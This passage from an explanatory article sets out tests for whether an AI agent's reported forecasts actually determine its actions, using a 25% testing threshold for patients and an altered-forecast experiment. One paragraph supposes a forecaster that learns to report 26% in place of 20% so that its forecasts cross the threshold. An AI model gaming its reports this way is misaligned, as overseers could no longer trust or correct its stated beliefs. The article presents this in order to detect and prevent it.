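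| Rule, with forecasts of 40% and 20% | 50 | 10 | 50 + 40 = 90 |

The rule's loss is 10 higher because it cannot distinguish the two groups. If the model can include the information it has in its forecasts, as in the last row, this difference disappears. Designers can therefore use the first test to estimate how much a separate rule would lose before they build one.

A reported forecast is guaranteed to explain an agent's action only if the agent has no other information about the case when it chooses. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) divides an agent into one model that writes down beliefs, each with a label for its uncertainty, and another that chooses actions. The second model sees the stated beliefs instead of the full history, but it also sees the newest observation. It can therefore react to something the beliefs leave out. This may improve performance, but it means that people cannot assume the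 beliefs explain the action. The two models are also trained together, so the labels could come to convey information beyond their stated meaning.

Even a sealed rule can't stop a forecaster from distorting its forecasts. If a model can infer that the threshold is 25%, and its training rewards the actions that result from its forecasts, it may learn to report 26% for patients it would otherwise rate at 20%. Engineers can remove this incentive by training the forecaster only for accuracy. They can also look for an unusual number of forecasts just above the threshold, and check whether the cluster moves when they change the threshold.

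### The altered-forecast test

The direct way to find out whether an agent uses its forecast is to change the forecast and see what happens:

1. Take a sample of past cases and keep everything about them fixed except the forecast.
2. Replace the forecast with several other values, some on each side of the point at which the action should change.
3. Run the rest of the system from there many times for each value, using the same software as in deployment, without letting the agent carry out the actions.
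4. Compare how often it chooses each action with what the stated objective requires.

With a threshold of 25%, the share of patients sent for testing might look like this:

| Forecast supplied | Rule that sees only the forecast | Agent that ignores the forecast | Agent that partly uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| 20% | 0% | 50% | 42% |
| 30% | 100% | 50% | 55% |
| 40% | 100% | 50% | 68% |

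The agent in the last column could pass Yamin and colleagues' second test, because it orders more tests as the forecast rises. But moving the forecast from 20% to 30%, across the threshold, changes its action in only about one case in eight, so a nurse who corrected its forecast would usually see no effect. With 400 runs for each value, the standard error of each share is at most 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell these three systems apart.

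The test needs a control, because any edit may change what a language model does. Engineers can reword the forecast without changing the number and count how often the action changes. They should also keep advice out of the edited forecast. The sentences that Okcu and colleagues inserted told the model which move was correct, so its strong response may show that it follows suggestions. The model might respond less to a changed probability.

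The engineers have to check that the action changes in the right direction and at the right point, not just that it changes. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the probes' estimates of the opponent's strategy into the prompt, the models' choices changed a lot, but their payoffs did not consistently improve.

An agent that can see the whole case may also have good reason to reject an altered forecast. If the file describes a patient with every symptom of an illness and testers change the forecast to 2%, the agent may be right to ignore it. Small changes near the threshold for acting are more plausible and so give a fairer test. If the agent overrides those too, the forecast is only one of several inputs to its decision, and people who want to control its actions by correcting the forecast will need a separate decision rule.
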